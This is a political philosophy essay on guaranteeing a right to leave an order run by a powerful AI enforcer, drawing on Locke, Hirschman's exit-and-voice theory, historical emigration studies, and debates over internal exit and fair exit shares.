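Lazar's deepest objection would hold even if leaving were easy and the alternatives good. Exit protects people from interference, but a ruler who tells them to accept the rules or leave is still their superior, and they have no part in deciding the rules they live under. He would base authority on people's opportunities to resist. If they can vote, protest and challenge their institutions without much personal sacrifice, and choose not to, their restraint is some sign that they endorse those institutions.

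AI can remove people's chances to disobey. Lazar imagines a virtual city, Pre-Emptopolis, whose software makes every forbidden act impossible. Residents can't break the rules, so their compliance isn't obedience and is no evidence of what they accept. They could refuse only by leaving, and only if the designers had built an exit.

Otsuka and Lazar disagree about whether people can agree to give up their equality with those who rule them. Otsuka thinks they can if they start from a fair position, whereas Lazar thinks the right to govern must come from the whole community through democratic procedures. Otsuka's view is plausible for a monastery that a person joins from outside, but much less plausible for a single enforcer that decides for itself what counts as a fair position.

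### An order with nowhere outside it

Locke's leavers could go to places that nobody possessed. An enforcer that controlled the whole Earth and the routes into space would leave no such places, and its peacekeeping rules would still apply to leavers on their island. For example, the coalition might require AI tutors only for those who stay but ban certain weapons everywhere. Parents who turned down a fair offer to leave might be said to have accepted the tutors, but staying cannot count as accepting the weapons ban, since it would have applied to them even if they had left.

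At best, staying expresses consent to the rules that a person could have escaped by leaving. If a rule still applies to people who leave, the enforcer can't claim that those who stayed agreed to it by staying, and the same will always be true of the enforcer's own supremacy. A ban on weapons of mass destruction may still be justified, but it would have to be justified by the need for peace, by fairness or by a democratic vote.

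Hume remarked that people who settled an uninhabited region would soon find their old prince still calling them his subjects. An enforcer that could take back the island at any time would be in much the same position as the prince.

### People born into the order

Locke held that parents cannot consent on behalf of their children, and that a child is subject to no government until it reaches the age of discretion, when it may choose. This suggests formally offering everyone who comes of age the chance to leave. But an eighteen-year-old with no experience of life elsewhere is poorly placed to choose for the next sixty years. If the offer were repeated every ten years, say, each decision to stay would apply only until the next offer.

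Ensuring that people know they can leave is a harder problem. The enforcer's AI tutors would teach every child in the coalition, and if they taught that allegiance comes with birth, Hume's point about belief would apply to the whole population. Lessons in how to leave, like those in Archipelago, would help, but someone other than the enforcer would need to check them.

### Digital minds

Nobody knows whether AI systems will have interests that matter morally, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends early work on institutions for the rights of digital beings. If digital beings could consent at all, the conditions under which staying counts as consent would need to be restated for them.

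Simmons requires people to be awake, which matters for digital minds because an operator can pause them. A thirty-day offer that expired during a pause would not be a real offer. Even a mind that ran for one hour a day would have only thirty hours to consider the offer, so the guarantee should count the time the mind is running.

If a mind agrees to stay and is then copied, the copy will remember agreeing, which is a reason to hold it to the agreement. But the copy has never had a chance to refuse, so it is more like a child, whom Locke thought a parent's consent could not bind. The safer rule is to ask each copy separately whether it agrees to stay, although also giving each copy a full share would give minds a reason to copy themselves.

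An operator could also manufacture consent. If a mind refused an offer, the operator could restore it to its earlier state and try different wording until it agreed. Or the operator could train minds that never wanted to leave. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, says that consent does not bind if someone obtains it through undue influence or an unfair bargaining advantage, and repeated resetting looks like a clear case of both. A mind that runs only on the enforcer's computers also has no real option to leave, because it would cease to exist without a computer to run on.

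### What a guarantee would need

Staying could count as consent only if the enforcer first told everyone that it would treat staying as agreement, and what they would be agreeing to. People would need repeated chances to refuse, through an office that the enforcer did not run and could not use to identify troublemakers. Those who refused would have to receive a fair share of resources and a choice of places where an ordinary person could live well, with help for families that would otherwise have to split up. Those who stayed would also need a way to object to particular rules without leaving.

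Few guarantees are likely to meet all of this, and even one that did would not answer Lazar's complaint about equality and self-rule. The number of people who stay can also be a misleading measure of consent. Suppose an enforcer halves the exit share and the number of leavers falls from ten thousand to one thousand. If staying counts as consent, nine thousand more people count as endorsing its rule because it treated them worse. A drafter would do better to state in the guarantee that nobody consents to anything by staying, and to leave the enforcer to justify its rule in some other way.

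## Whether a secure exit weakens reform from within

An exit guarantee could hurt people who never use it. The ten thousand who want to leave are probably the coalition's most determined opponents of compulsory AI tutors. If they leave for their island, a family that also dislikes the tutors but wants to stay near its relatives loses the best organizers on its side, and the rule becomes harder to change.

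### Hirschman's theory

The economist Albert Hirschman set out this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organization such as a shop, school or state is getting worse, its members can leave, which he calls exit, or try to change it from within through complaints, arguments, protests or votes, which he calls voice. Either can prompt a recovery, because the organization loses money or members through exit and its managers learn what is wrong through voice.

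But exit can also weaken voice, because the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave. A shop that raises its prices first loses the customers who barely thought its goods worth the old price, but if its goods get worse, it may first lose its keenest customers, who mind the change most and will pay more for something better elsewhere. These customers are also the most likely to complain. Similarly, when a state school declines, the parents who care most about education may move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people who would have pressed it to improve.

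Hirschman had noticed this in Nigeria, where the railways kept performing badly even though lorries competed with them for long-distance freight. The managers did not much mind losing customers, because they could count on public money to cover the losses. The customers who would have complained the most had already switched to lorries. Hirschman concluded that competition from lorries made reform of the railways less likely.

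Albert Hirschman argues that loyalty, an attachment that makes leaving painful, can keep the members who care most around long enough to try speaking up. Loyalty helps most if they could still leave, because a complaint carries more weight when the person making it might go. The chance to leave therefore makes people less willing to speak up but gives those who do more influence.

### When a threat to leave works

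*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns the theory into a game between a government and a citizen or group. The government has taken something worth 1 from the group. The group can accept this and get 0, leave and get *E*, or protest, which lowers its payoff by *c*. If it protests, the government either returns what it took or ignores the protest, in which case the group decides whether to leave. If the group stays, the government gains *L* in work, investment or political support.

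Suppose the tutoring rule is worth 1 to the coalition and −1 to the ten thousand, and protesting lowers the ten thousand's payoff by 0.2. With an exit guarantee, leaving is worth 0.5 to them. Without one, leaving would ruin them, so *E* is −0.5. The table gives the outcome for a coalition that needs them (*L* = 3) and for one that hardly needs them (*L* = 0.1).

| | Coalition needs the group | Coalition hardly needs the group |
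|---|---|---|
| No exit guarantee | The group puts up with the rule. Group 0, coalition 4 | The group puts up with the rule. Group 0, coalition 1.1 |
| Exit guarantee | The group protests and the coalition drops the rule. Group 0.8, coalition 3 | The group leaves. Group 0.5, coalition 1 |

A threat to leave can get a ruling coalition to drop a rule only if the coalition depends on the people who would go. If it needs the ten thousand people threatening to leave, its payoff is 3 from dropping the rule and 1 from letting them go, so it drops the rule. If it hardly needs them, the payoff from dropping the rule falls to 0.1 while the payoff from letting them go is still 1, so it lets them go. They must also have somewhere to go, because otherwise the coalition can safely ignore them even if it needs them.

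Clark and colleagues add that a government that anticipates this will not provoke people it needs if they can leave. The most powerful groups may therefore never protest, so it is risky to judge a group's influence by counting demonstrations.

In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, Gehlbach (2006) examines when people will organize. In his model, leaders and citizens divide a total of 1. Organized citizens bargain and get what they would have by leaving, plus half of what the two sides gain by staying together. Unorganized citizens get just enough to keep them from leaving. If each side would have 0.2 after the citizens left, staying together gains the two sides 0.6, so organized citizens get 0.5 and unorganized ones get 0.2. If organizing uses up 0.2, the citizens still end up with 0.3, so it is worth doing.

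If an exit guarantee raised the value of leaving to 0.5, organized citizens would get 0.65 and unorganized ones 0.5. Organizing would gain them only 0.15, so it would no longer be worthwhile. The guarantee would end the protest movement, but citizens would get 0.5 instead of 0.3, so a weaker voice does not always mean worse treatment.

That good result depends on the leaders having enough to lose if citizens leave. If they would still have 0.6 afterward, they would offer at most 0.4 to keep them, and citizens who could get 0.5 elsewhere would leave. Citizens whose exit was worth only 0.2 would do even worse. They would gain just 0.1 by organizing against such leaders, so they would stay quiet and get 0.2. Gehlbach sees something like this in Russia in the 1990s, where workers often put up with long wage delays instead of striking. The delays were concentrated among employers that dominated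 the local labour market and had little to fear from workers leaving.

### What happened when people could leave

For most of its history, East Germany fitted Hirschman's original theory. Even after the Berlin Wall went up, at least 10,000 people a year moved to West Germany, where they became citizens automatically and could keep their language. The regime also pushed some of its loudest critics to leave. After Soviet forces crushed an uprising in 1953, there was little open protest for decades.

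In East Germany in 1989, exit and protest grew together. Tens of thousands of people left through Hungary after it opened its border with Austria, and crowds gathered in Leipzig. Lohmann notes in a review of research on the protests that people demonstrated on thirteen Mondays in a row from 25 September, and that more than 300,000 turned out on 6 November, three days before the Wall fell.

Hirschman (1993) accepted that exit and voice had reinforced each other this time. He thought the regime's failure to stop the exodus showed everyone that the state was losing its authority. People who had hidden their discontent could also see how many others shared it. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that the exodus gave protesters an event to rally around without an organization to lead them. Many demonstrators wanted to change their country, and some chanted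 "We're staying here".

This effect has limits. Gehlbach reports that Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compared emigration with protest across East German counties and municipalities, and found that places with more emigration had more protest, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, places with more emigration had less protest, presumably because too few friends and colleagues remained to organize anything. This is a correlation, and other things also changed in 1989. The Soviet Union had not intervened against reform in Poland and Hungary, so protest probably looked safer whether or not anyone was leaving.

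The best-known attempt to test whether emigration causes political change concerns Sweden, where 1.3 million people, about a quarter of the population, emigrated between 1860 and 1920. Bad local government might itself drive people out, so a simple comparison of places with high and low emigration could mislead. *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (Karadja and Prawitz, 2018) therefore uses the frosts that ruined harvests between 1864 and 1867. Families hit by frost were more likely to leave if they lived near one of the two main emigration ports. The first emigrants sent letters and prepaid tickets home, so others followed for decades. The study isolates the emigration that came from the combination of frost and a nearby port, controlling for each separately.

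Municipalities with more emigration later had more union and Social Democratic Party members, more participation in the 1909 general strike, and higher welfare spending. Employers often fired, evicted or blacklisted union members, and Karadja and Prawitz think the option to leave made activism safer. In the town of Ljusne, one employer owned every building and banned unions. More than a hundred workers emigrated in 1906 after it fired leading activists.

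Per Pettersson-Lidbom disputes the result. He calculates that about 30 per cent of Swedish emigrants are missing from the data and finds no relationship between emigration and politics after correcting for this. He also thinks the method does not fully separate the effects of emigration from other effects of the weather. In *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom* (2020), Karadja and Prawitz answered that his argument about the missing emigrants contradicts the result of his own test. In a 2022 comment with the same title as the original study, *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, Pettersson-Lidbom objected that they had not controlled for migration within Sweden. The statistical finding is therefore in doubt, but Swedish elites clearly worried about emigration. Landowners feared a shortage of labour and others a shortage of conscripts, and in 1913 a public commission recommended reforms to persuade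 people to stay, rather than restrictions on leaving.

The political scientist Emily Sellars (2016) found the opposite pattern in Mexico, where the government was breaking up large estates and giving land to villagers. She compared areas of high and low emigration before and after the American stock market crash of 1929, which halted migration to the United States. Land reform had lagged in the high-emigration areas before the crash, but this reversed after 1930. According to a summary of her later research from the University of Oxford, people in Mexico up to 2000 and in El Salvador from the 1960s to the 1980s also mobilized more, and governments redistributed more land, when leaving became harder.

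These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different effects. Sellars compares times when people could leave with times when they could not. A villager who can earn good wages in Texas this year has less reason to join a risky campaign for land. Karadja and Prawitz measure how decades of emigration affected the people who stayed. A Swede with a cousin in Minnesota could join a union knowing he had somewhere to go if he lost his job.

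Dependence on the people leaving may explain more of the difference. Swedish employers needed the workers who were leaving, whereas Mexican landowners were probably somewhat relieved when villagers who wanted part of their estates went north. East Germany also depended on its people, though this was hard to see while the Wall kept them in. Its exodus was also sudden, so it revealed something new about the regime, which a steady flow of emigrants would not have done.

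Leonard Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* criticises Clark, Golder and Golder for leaving out how limits on exit can spur people to act together. On his view, people have influence when leaving is easy, because they can threaten to go, and when it is very hard, because they have to fight. They have the least influence in between, when enough of them can leave to weaken a movement but too few to worry the ruler. An exit guarantee that only a determined minority could use might put people under an AI-enforced order in this position.

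### If the enforcer needs nobody

AI would push *L* towards zero, since the enforcer would no longer need its subjects and might even gain when they left. In Gehlbach's model, leaders always benefit from making protest harder but do not always benefit from blocking exit, since people who can leave are less likely to organize. Hirschman remarked in 1970 that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, and that the region's generous tradition of asylum helped keep critics quiet. So an enforcer's willingness to grant an exit guarantee does not prove good intentions, especially if it is also restricting protest.

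But if the enforcer really needs nobody, the people who stay lose less than this suggests. In Clark and colleagues' model, such a ruler ignores protest whether or not anyone can leave. If the ten thousand were kept in their valley, the other families would have more company but would still have the tutors.

The danger to reform is greater early on, while an order is becoming independent of its people but still needs some of them, or while elections and courts can still bind it. Reformers might then be able to secure lasting limits on its power. If the guarantee took effect during this period and the most determined reformers left, everyone else could lose the last good chance of reform. This is a reason to negotiate the guarantee early but to be careful about encouraging people to use it immediately.

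Voice might also influence an enforcer that depends on nobody but wants to govern well. Clark and colleagues assume that the government harms the citizen on purpose, whereas Hirschman was mostly thinking of managers who would fix a problem if they knew about it. A well-meaning enforcer would learn from complaints, and would learn less if its most attentive critics had left.

The main reply to this worry is that the guarantee protects the people who leave, even if it does nothing for anyone else. Heins (2020) quotes Hirschman on the young Jews who, like him, emigrated after Hitler took power and left a badly weakened community behind. Hirschman suspected that "a carefully repressed sense of guilt" was the true origin of his book, but he also said that effective voice was no longer practically possible by then, whether one left or stayed. It would be hard to argue that he should have stayed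 for the sake of reform. People whose objections are less urgent may owe more to those they leave behind, but that is a weak reason for the enforcer to hold them.

A departing community can also show others that a different way of life works. In the 18th century, the French statesman Turgot hoped that America, by taking in the oppressed, would force European governments to be just. The Swedish evidence gives this only limited support. Karadja and Prawitz looked for signs that emigrants had passed American attitudes back home, and found that emigration had not increased membership of free churches or temperance lodges, two movements with strong American influence. A successful island would still help parents decide whether to follow, provided the enforcer could not block or falsify news from it.

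The exit share could make up for some of the lost dependence. Suppose that departure costs the coalition *s* in resources, so that it keeps only 1 − *s* if the ten thousand go. It will then drop the rule if *L* is greater than 1 − *s*. With *L* at 0.1, the share must cost the coalition more than 0.9. But a successful protest would bring the ten thousand only 0.8, so if leaving is worth more than that to them, they will go without protesting. The threat to leave therefore works only if the share costs the coalition considerably more than the ten thousand would gain by leaving. This is possible, since they would also lose their homes and some of their relatives. A costly share also gives the coalition a stronger motive to break its promise.

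### Keeping reform possible

For a drafter who wants to protect voice as well as exit, the main choice is whether to include a right of return. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights pairs the right to leave one's country with a right to come back to it. Governments that want to be rid of a critic have reason to deny the right to come back. In 1976 East Germany let the dissident singer Wolf Biermann tour West Germany, then took away his citizenship so that he could not go home. If leavers can return, an enforcer gains less by driving its critics out, and people who come back can describe what they saw. A right of return also makes leaving less frightening, so more people may leave, though fewer will stay away permanently.

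The right to return needs some limits, or people could collect a share, spend it and come back for another. The guarantee might require those who return to hand back whatever remains of their share, and bar them from claiming a second. It should also specify whether the right extends to children born in the departing community. They had no part in the decision to leave, which is a good reason to include them.

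Leavers could also keep their votes for a time. Britain let its citizens abroad vote for 15 years after they left, then removed the limit in 2024. Votes on standing conditions should last as long as the conditions do, because those conditions continue to bind leavers. The usual objection, that people should not vote on rules they no longer live under, does not apply to them. A small community would still be outvoted, so a seat on whatever body reviews the conditions would help it more than votes would.

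A community could leave in stages, with a thousand people going first to build houses and the rest following over several years. Those still in the valley could keep campaigning, and they would have a better idea of what leaving involves and be able to threaten it more credibly. The inverted U in East Germany gives some support for this, since once emigration passed a certain level, places that had lost more people had less protest. But the community should choose the pace, because staging set by the enforcer would only delay people's departure.

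The guarantee should also protect people who threaten to leave and then stay. East Germans who applied to emigrate often lost their jobs, so applying was dangerous for anyone undecided. Under a better rule, the ten thousand could give notice that they will leave unless the coalition changes the tutoring rule within a year. The coalition would have to answer publicly and could not punish anyone for signing. Each signatory could withdraw at any time without losing the right to give notice again.

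## Whether a community that leaves must let its own members leave

Suppose the ten thousand have governed their island for twenty years. A seventeen-year-old born there wants to train as a doctor in the coalition's territory, but the elders forbid her to go. If the coalition fetches her, it interferes with people who left to escape its interference. If it does nothing, its promise to the founders leaves her under a government she never chose and cannot leave. A drafter therefore has to decide whether the guarantee includes internal exit (a member's right to leave a departing community) and how far the enforcer may go to protect that right.

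### Kukathas's bare right to leave

Chandran Kukathas would give a community's members the right to leave and very little else. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he describes a free society as a collection of self-governing communities that tolerate one another. Each community may be as strict and unequal as it likes, and members who refuse to follow its rules can leave or be expelled. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that this freedom is valuable even to people who care little for freedom, because it lets them live by their beliefs, whether or not they chose those beliefs.

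Kukathas starts from the fact that people disagree about how to live. Some communities prize personal autonomy and others do not, so a government that made them all promote autonomy would impose some communities' ideal on the others. But no community has the authority to make anyone belong to it. *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’* (Fagan, 2006) quotes Kukathas's conclusion that the right to leave is the individual's only fundamental right and holds whether or not the community recognizes it. All other rights either follow from this one or are the community's to grant.

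This suits a departing community well, because if the coalition could reform any custom it disliked, the ten thousand would have moved without escaping its rule. But Kukathas also wrote, in a 1992 article, that people are substantively free to leave a group only if there is a wider society open to them. A member of an ordinary religious sect may find that society in the next town, but for someone on a remote island or in an orbital habitat, it may be only the enforcer's own territory. The enforcer would then have to promise to collect anyone who wants to leave the community and take them in.

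### Who is able to leave

Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, objected in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many traditional communities, girls get less schooling than their brothers, marry younger, and learn from childhood that their place is in the family. By the time a woman has reason to leave, she may have children and no money or trade. Her brother has less reason to leave and could do so more easily. If Hirschman was right that being able to leave gives a person's complaints more weight, her brother will also have more say than she does if they both stay.

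Fagan uses Sawitri Saharso's research on Hindustani women in the Netherlands whose husbands abused them to illustrate the problem. The women had the same legal right to divorce as other married women there. But they had generally grown up believing that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally, and their families were often too afraid of disgrace to take them back. Some women in this position can hardly imagine who they would be after leaving. The research covers one community, and Fagan accepts that many people leave strict communities and thrive. But the research shows that people with the same legal rights can have very unequal chances of escape. It also undermines a common view, set out in Weinstock's *Beyond exit rights* (2009), that people who stay despite robust exit rights must value their membership.

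Gay people and religious doubters can be in much the same position. Green (1994), in *Internal Minorities and their Rights*, calls such people internal minorities, meaning minorities within a minority, and argues that they have rights against their own group even while they stay. Unlike club members, most people in a religion or culture never chose to join it, and leaving is risky and disorienting. On this view, the coalition could not just tell the island's dissenters that they are free to go. They would also need protection while they stay, such as bans on slavery and torture.

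Kukathas argues, in a passage quoted in Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005), that people who would lose a great deal by leaving may still be free to leave. An employer who doubles a worker's pay gives her more to lose by leaving, but nobody would say he had imprisoned her. Kukathas also distrusts the governments that would rescue members, since many have mistreated minorities in the name of improving them. *Exit, freedom, and gender* (Kukathas, 2012) opens with a letter that the Javanese noblewoman Raden Adjeng Kartini wrote in 1899. She thought she could break with her country's old traditions, but she felt more firmly bound by her love for her parents. No government could have loosened that bond, and few people would want a government to try.

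He is right that being able to leave only at great loss is different from being unable to leave, but this does not settle which losses a guarantee should cover. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share his aim of protecting conscience but think that people need more than the right he proposes, including the means to leave and the ability to judge their own situation. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that the choice between state intervention and a bare right to leave seems so stark only because scholars have overlooked how the state itself helps make women and girls vulnerable. An enforcer could easily contribute to such vulnerability, for example by paying all ten thousand shares to the elders, which would make everyone else depend on them.

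### Which costs the enforcer may offset

*Culture and Equality* (2001), by the political theorist Brian Barry, offers a way to decide which obstacles to leaving the enforcer should address. It divides the losses a person faces on leaving a group into three kinds, which Barry calls intrinsic, associative and external costs. Intrinsic costs are part of what leaving means. Associative costs arise when other people exercise their freedom to avoid the person who left. External costs are losses that the group has no right to impose.

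| Cost | Example on the island | What the enforcer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | She can no longer take part in rites reserved for members | Nothing |
| Associative | Her old friends refuse to see her | Help her meet people elsewhere, but not force her friends to see her |
| External | The elders keep her savings | Make the elders return them, or compensate her |

Barry says that a group may make membership depend on obeying unequal rules, but may not impose "gratuitous losses" on those who leave or are expelled. This part of his book is reprinted in *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy* (Matravers and Pike, 2003).

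In a small community, one act can cause more than one kind of loss. If everybody on the island shuns a baker who has left the church, she loses both her friends and her customers. Her neighbours are within their rights, so the enforcer should not order them to buy her bread, but it can still make sure she has enough money to open a bakery somewhere else.

### The Hutterite cases

In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada decided what a communal group owed to members it had expelled. The group was a Manitoba colony of Hutterites, Christians who live in farming colonies and own their property in common. The colony had expelled men who joined another church, and they sued for a share of the property, having worked there for years. The court upheld the articles they had signed, which said that everything belonged to the colony and that anyone who left or was expelled would get nothing.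 One judge dissented because he thought religious freedom had to include the freedom to change one's religion.

Losing the product of years of work looks like an external cost by Barry's test. But the colony had a serious defence, because common ownership was part of its religion, and if it had to pay everyone who left, it might have to sell the land that the others lived on.

The Supreme Court of Canada was less deferential in 1992, when the Lakeside Colony asked it to remove Daniel Hofer senior and several others from colony land. The colony had invited Hofer to a hearing before a higher church court, but its lawyers then wrote that he was already expelled and must leave before the hearing date. The court refused to enforce the expulsion because the colony had not given him proper notice or a fair chance to respond. It would not rule on doctrine, but it intervened because property and civil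 rights were at stake. The decision protects members against hasty expulsion, but it doesn't entitle them to any property if the colony follows the right procedure.

### A clause for adults

A clause on members' right to leave their community could begin by guaranteeing that any adult may leave at any time, and that no oath or founding charter can waive this right. An outside officer would explain the right to every member at sixteen and again every few years, since elders have little reason to publicize it.

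Members would also need a safe way to ask to leave. A helpline would miss many of the people Okin had in mind, because making the call could give them away. It would be safer for every adult to meet the officer alone once a year, so that attending wouldn't reveal who wanted to leave. If the island had seven thousand adults and each meeting took fifteen minutes, the meetings would take 1,750 hours a year, about one full-time job. Anyone who asked to go should be able to leave straight from the meeting, because going home first might be dangerous.

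The Hutterite men left with nothing because the colony held all the property. Suppose each founder's exit share is worth 100. If the community gets all of it, later leavers could be as badly off as those men. If every member can withdraw the full 100 at any time, the community would struggle to build a power station, because a rumour that people were leaving could set off something like a bank run. One compromise would give the community 80 per founder and put the other 20 in a fund outside the island, in the member's name, where the elders could not spend it or borrow against it.

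This creates a temptation to expel people. Ten thousand founders would have 800,000 in common, or 80 each. If they expelled three thousand, the remaining seven thousand would have about 114 each. Expelled members should therefore take their share of the common property too, in instalments if necessary, so that nobody profits from expelling them. The same should apply to anyone who leaves because the elders made her life unbearable. Many labour laws similarly treat a worker whose employer drives her to resign as dismissed.

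Members born on the island would have no portion of their own unless someone paid for it. The community could pay into the outside fund at each birth, which would also stop it from growing faster than it could provide for members who might want to leave.

### Children

The rules for children are the hardest to write, because the ten thousand left after disagreeing about how to teach them. *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) is the best-known case on the subject. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three Amish fathers kept theirs at home after the eighth grade, at fourteen or fifteen, and a court fined each father five dollars. The United States Supreme Court sided with the fathers because it thought high school would endanger their religious way of life and that the Amish already trained their children well for it. Justice Douglas partly dissented and wanted to hear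 from the children. He wrote that a child who hoped to be a pianist or an astronaut would have to break with the Amish tradition.

The Amish ask their young people whether they want to join. Mazie (2005), in *Consenting Adults?*, describes rumspringa, a period that starts at sixteen and lasts a year or more, when they may try cars, alcohol and rock and roll before deciding on baptism. By most estimates, more than four in five join the church. Many are no doubt content, but a teenager with eight years of schooling whose friends and relatives are all Amish has little to go to outside the community. Mazie concludes that people who would leave such groups alone greatly underestimate what a meaningful right of exit requires, and that those who would promote autonomy fail to see how much they would have to intervene to provide it.

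The guarantee could specify what children must learn and leave the teaching to the community. By sixteen, they should be able to read a language used outside the community, know enough mathematics and science to start ordinary training there, and have some idea of how other people live. The ten thousand could teach all this without AI tutors, and an outside examiner would check the results. UniGov's compulsory class in Archipelago has a similar purpose. Some parents would object to the lessons as well as to the tutors. The guarantee would have to overrule them on the lessons, because otherwise their children could not use their right to leave.

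Sixteen would be a reasonable age to let children leave alone, with a right to return. Younger children would stay with their parents unless they were in serious danger, but an outside officer should still hear them in private. If one parent left and the other stayed, a court outside the community should decide where the children lived, so that the elders could not make a mother stay on the island by keeping her children there.

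### Minds made never to want to leave

A community could also keep its members by ensuring that none ever wanted to leave. Fagan quotes Kukathas's view that people's preferences have "no bearing" on whether they are free, which depends only on whether they may act on them. Similarly, Barry says in the essay that Matravers and Pike reprint that sailors have an opportunity to leave harbour when the wind and tide are right, even if a religious omen persuades them to stay. This reasoning is sensible for ordinary believers, who would otherwise count as unfree simply because they believed. But if the elders could edit a child's brain so that she never wanted to leave, both arguments would imply that she was as free to go as anyone else.

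Every upbringing shapes what people want, so a clause cannot forbid all influence, but it could forbid making another person incapable of wanting to leave. People from even the strictest homes sometimes change their minds after an argument or an injury, and someone altered in this way would lose that possibility. Adults who want this done to themselves are a harder case. A believer might ask her AI assistant to keep her faithful for life by steering her away from doubts. Forbidding this would be heavy-handed, but the guarantee could require her to spend one month a year without the assistant's steering and then decide whether to resume it.

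Departure figures would give some warning of tampering. If each adult normally had a 1 per cent chance of leaving in a year, independently of the others, a community of a hundred adults would have only about a 5 per cent chance of going three years without losing anyone. A longer run without departures would justify a closer look, though it would not prove tampering by itself, since people may be happy there.

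Digital minds would be easier to tamper with and harder to check. An operator could reset a mind that had asked to leave until it agreed to stay, and an officer who visited a few days later would find a contented mind with no memory of the request. No court has faced such a case, so any remedy is untested. The guarantee could require the system to record each request outside the community at once and keep it in force for every restored version of the mind until that version withdrew it in private. But the operator could run the mind offline and connect it only after it had stopped asking. To prevent that, the computers would need tamper-proof records of every hour the mind ran. The mind's portion of the exit share would also have to include somewhere else for it to run.

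### Inspection without surveillance

The ten thousand might reasonably complain that they have exchanged AI tutors for yearly interviews, school examinations and an outside court. The enforcer could also abuse these arrangements by having its officers gather intelligence, or lure teenagers away with cars and university places until the community died out.

Much of this danger comes from letting the enforcer do the inspecting and set the terms. The officers could instead come from other departing communities, which would have a reason to keep inspection modest because they would be inspected too. The officers need to know only whether a person wants to leave and whether anyone is stopping her, not what she believes, and they do not need cameras or access to messages. The enforcer would step in only if the community held someone back. The guarantee would also fix in advance what people who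 leave the community receive, so that the enforcer could not raise its offer to empty a community it disliked.

Yearly meetings with an officer will miss some people. A woman whose husband beats her may tell the officer that all is well because she loves him or fears for her sister. Constant monitoring would find more such cases, but it would subject the whole island to the kind of power its founders left to escape, so it is better to accept that some will be missed. The case for closer inspection is stronger for digital minds, because an operator can erase a mind's memory of asking to leave. Only communities that want to run such minds should have to accept the hardware records.

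## Setting the share that leavers take

Members who leave the island can withdraw a portion of what the community holds, so the amount they can take depends on what the ten thousand received when they left the coalition. One possible rule for setting this exit share would give the ten thousand about three megawatts, the output of a single wind turbine, while another would give them more than twenty million times the power humanity uses today.

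### Why leavers have a claim

Locke thought that God gave the world to humanity in common, and that people come to own parts of it by working on them. Section 27 of his *Second Treatise* adds the condition that "enough, and as good" must remain for others, which philosophers call the Lockean proviso. A man who drinks from a river wrongs nobody, because the next person still has a whole river. An enforcer that claimed all the land and sunlight would break the proviso.

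Taken literally, though, the proviso would forbid almost all property, as Nozick explains in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Eventually somebody arrives to find no good land left, so whoever took the last good plot broke the proviso. But then the person before him broke it too, because she left him no plot that he could rightfully take. The same reasoning applies to everyone who took land earlier, back to the first farmer.

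Nozick's weaker reading lets people take things as long as nobody is worse off than if those things had stayed unowned, so a landless labourer who eats better than a forager has no complaint. Locke had hinted at this when he wrote that a king in America lived worse than a day labourer in England. Nozick thought this baseline was so low that private property would hardly ever leave anyone below it, except in a catastrophe or a situation like a desert island. For example, the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, and the owner of an island may not order a castaway back into the sea. An enforcer that owned every habitable place would be in much the same position. So even Nozick's reading gives leavers something, though perhaps no more than they could have got by foraging on unowned land.

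The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected, in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), that Nozick compares ownership only with leaving things unowned. Suppose two people each get 5 a year from common land. One fences it all and hires the other, output rises to 20, and he pays her 6. She is better off than before, so by Nozick's test she has no complaint. But she could have fenced the land and hired him, or they could have run the farm together and had 10 each. I find no good answer in Nozick, who would need to explain why fencing the land first should count for so much.

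Left-libertarians agree with Nozick that people own themselves and what they make, but hold that natural resources belong to everyone equally. Hillel Steiner, in *An Essay on Rights* (1994), would have owners pay the full rental value of their land and other natural resources into a global fund, which would pay everyone the same amount. Peter Vallentyne would also charge owners the competitive value of what they claim, but would use the money to make people's opportunities for well-being more equal. Otsuka's equally advantageous share, which he needed for his theory of consent, likewise depends on how well people can live with what they get. Suppose two leavers share 4 units of energy, and one needs 3 to run medical equipment and live as well as the other does on 1. Steiner would give them 2 each, while Otsuka would give 3 to the first and 1 to the second.

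Steiner's measure suits an exit guarantee better because nobody has to judge how well each leaver's life is going, and an enforcer should not collect the information needed to judge that. The guarantee could add a fixed supplement for disability.

### What goes into the pot

People made much of what the coalition owns, including its power stations, chips and medicines. The obvious objection to sharing these is that they belong to whoever made or paid for them. The economist Israel Kirzner went further and argued that a resource nobody knew how to use is in effect the creation of the person who discovers a use for it. On his view, even sunlight in space might belong to the first company to work out how to collect it.

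Left-libertarians reply that the builder of a solar collector owns the collector but not the sunlight. Suppose a collector in a good orbit yields 100 a year and costs 40 a year to build and run. Rival builders would pay up to 60 a year for the orbit, so 60 is the value of the natural resource and belongs in the pot. If AI-run factories cut the cost to 5, the orbit's value rises to 95. Automation therefore strengthens the case for sharing, provided that builders compete. If the coalition held the only working design, it could keep most of the gain and call it a return on its invention.

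Thomas Paine made a similar argument about farmland in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). Farmers had improved the land but had not created it, so landowners owed everyone else a ground rent. He proposed paying every person £15 at 21, well over half a year's wages for a farm labourer, and £10 a year from age 50. A 10 per cent inheritance tax would cover most of the cost. In *The Stakeholder Society* (1999), Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott proposed giving young Americans $80,000 each, funded at first by a 2 per cent annual wealth tax. They saw the stake as a fair start that citizens owe one another, so they did not try to separate natural wealth from wealth that people create.

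No country has adopted either plan. In 2005, Britain began a much smaller scheme that put £250 into an account for each newborn, or £500 if the family was poor. A new government ended the payments within six years, although children who already had accounts kept them.

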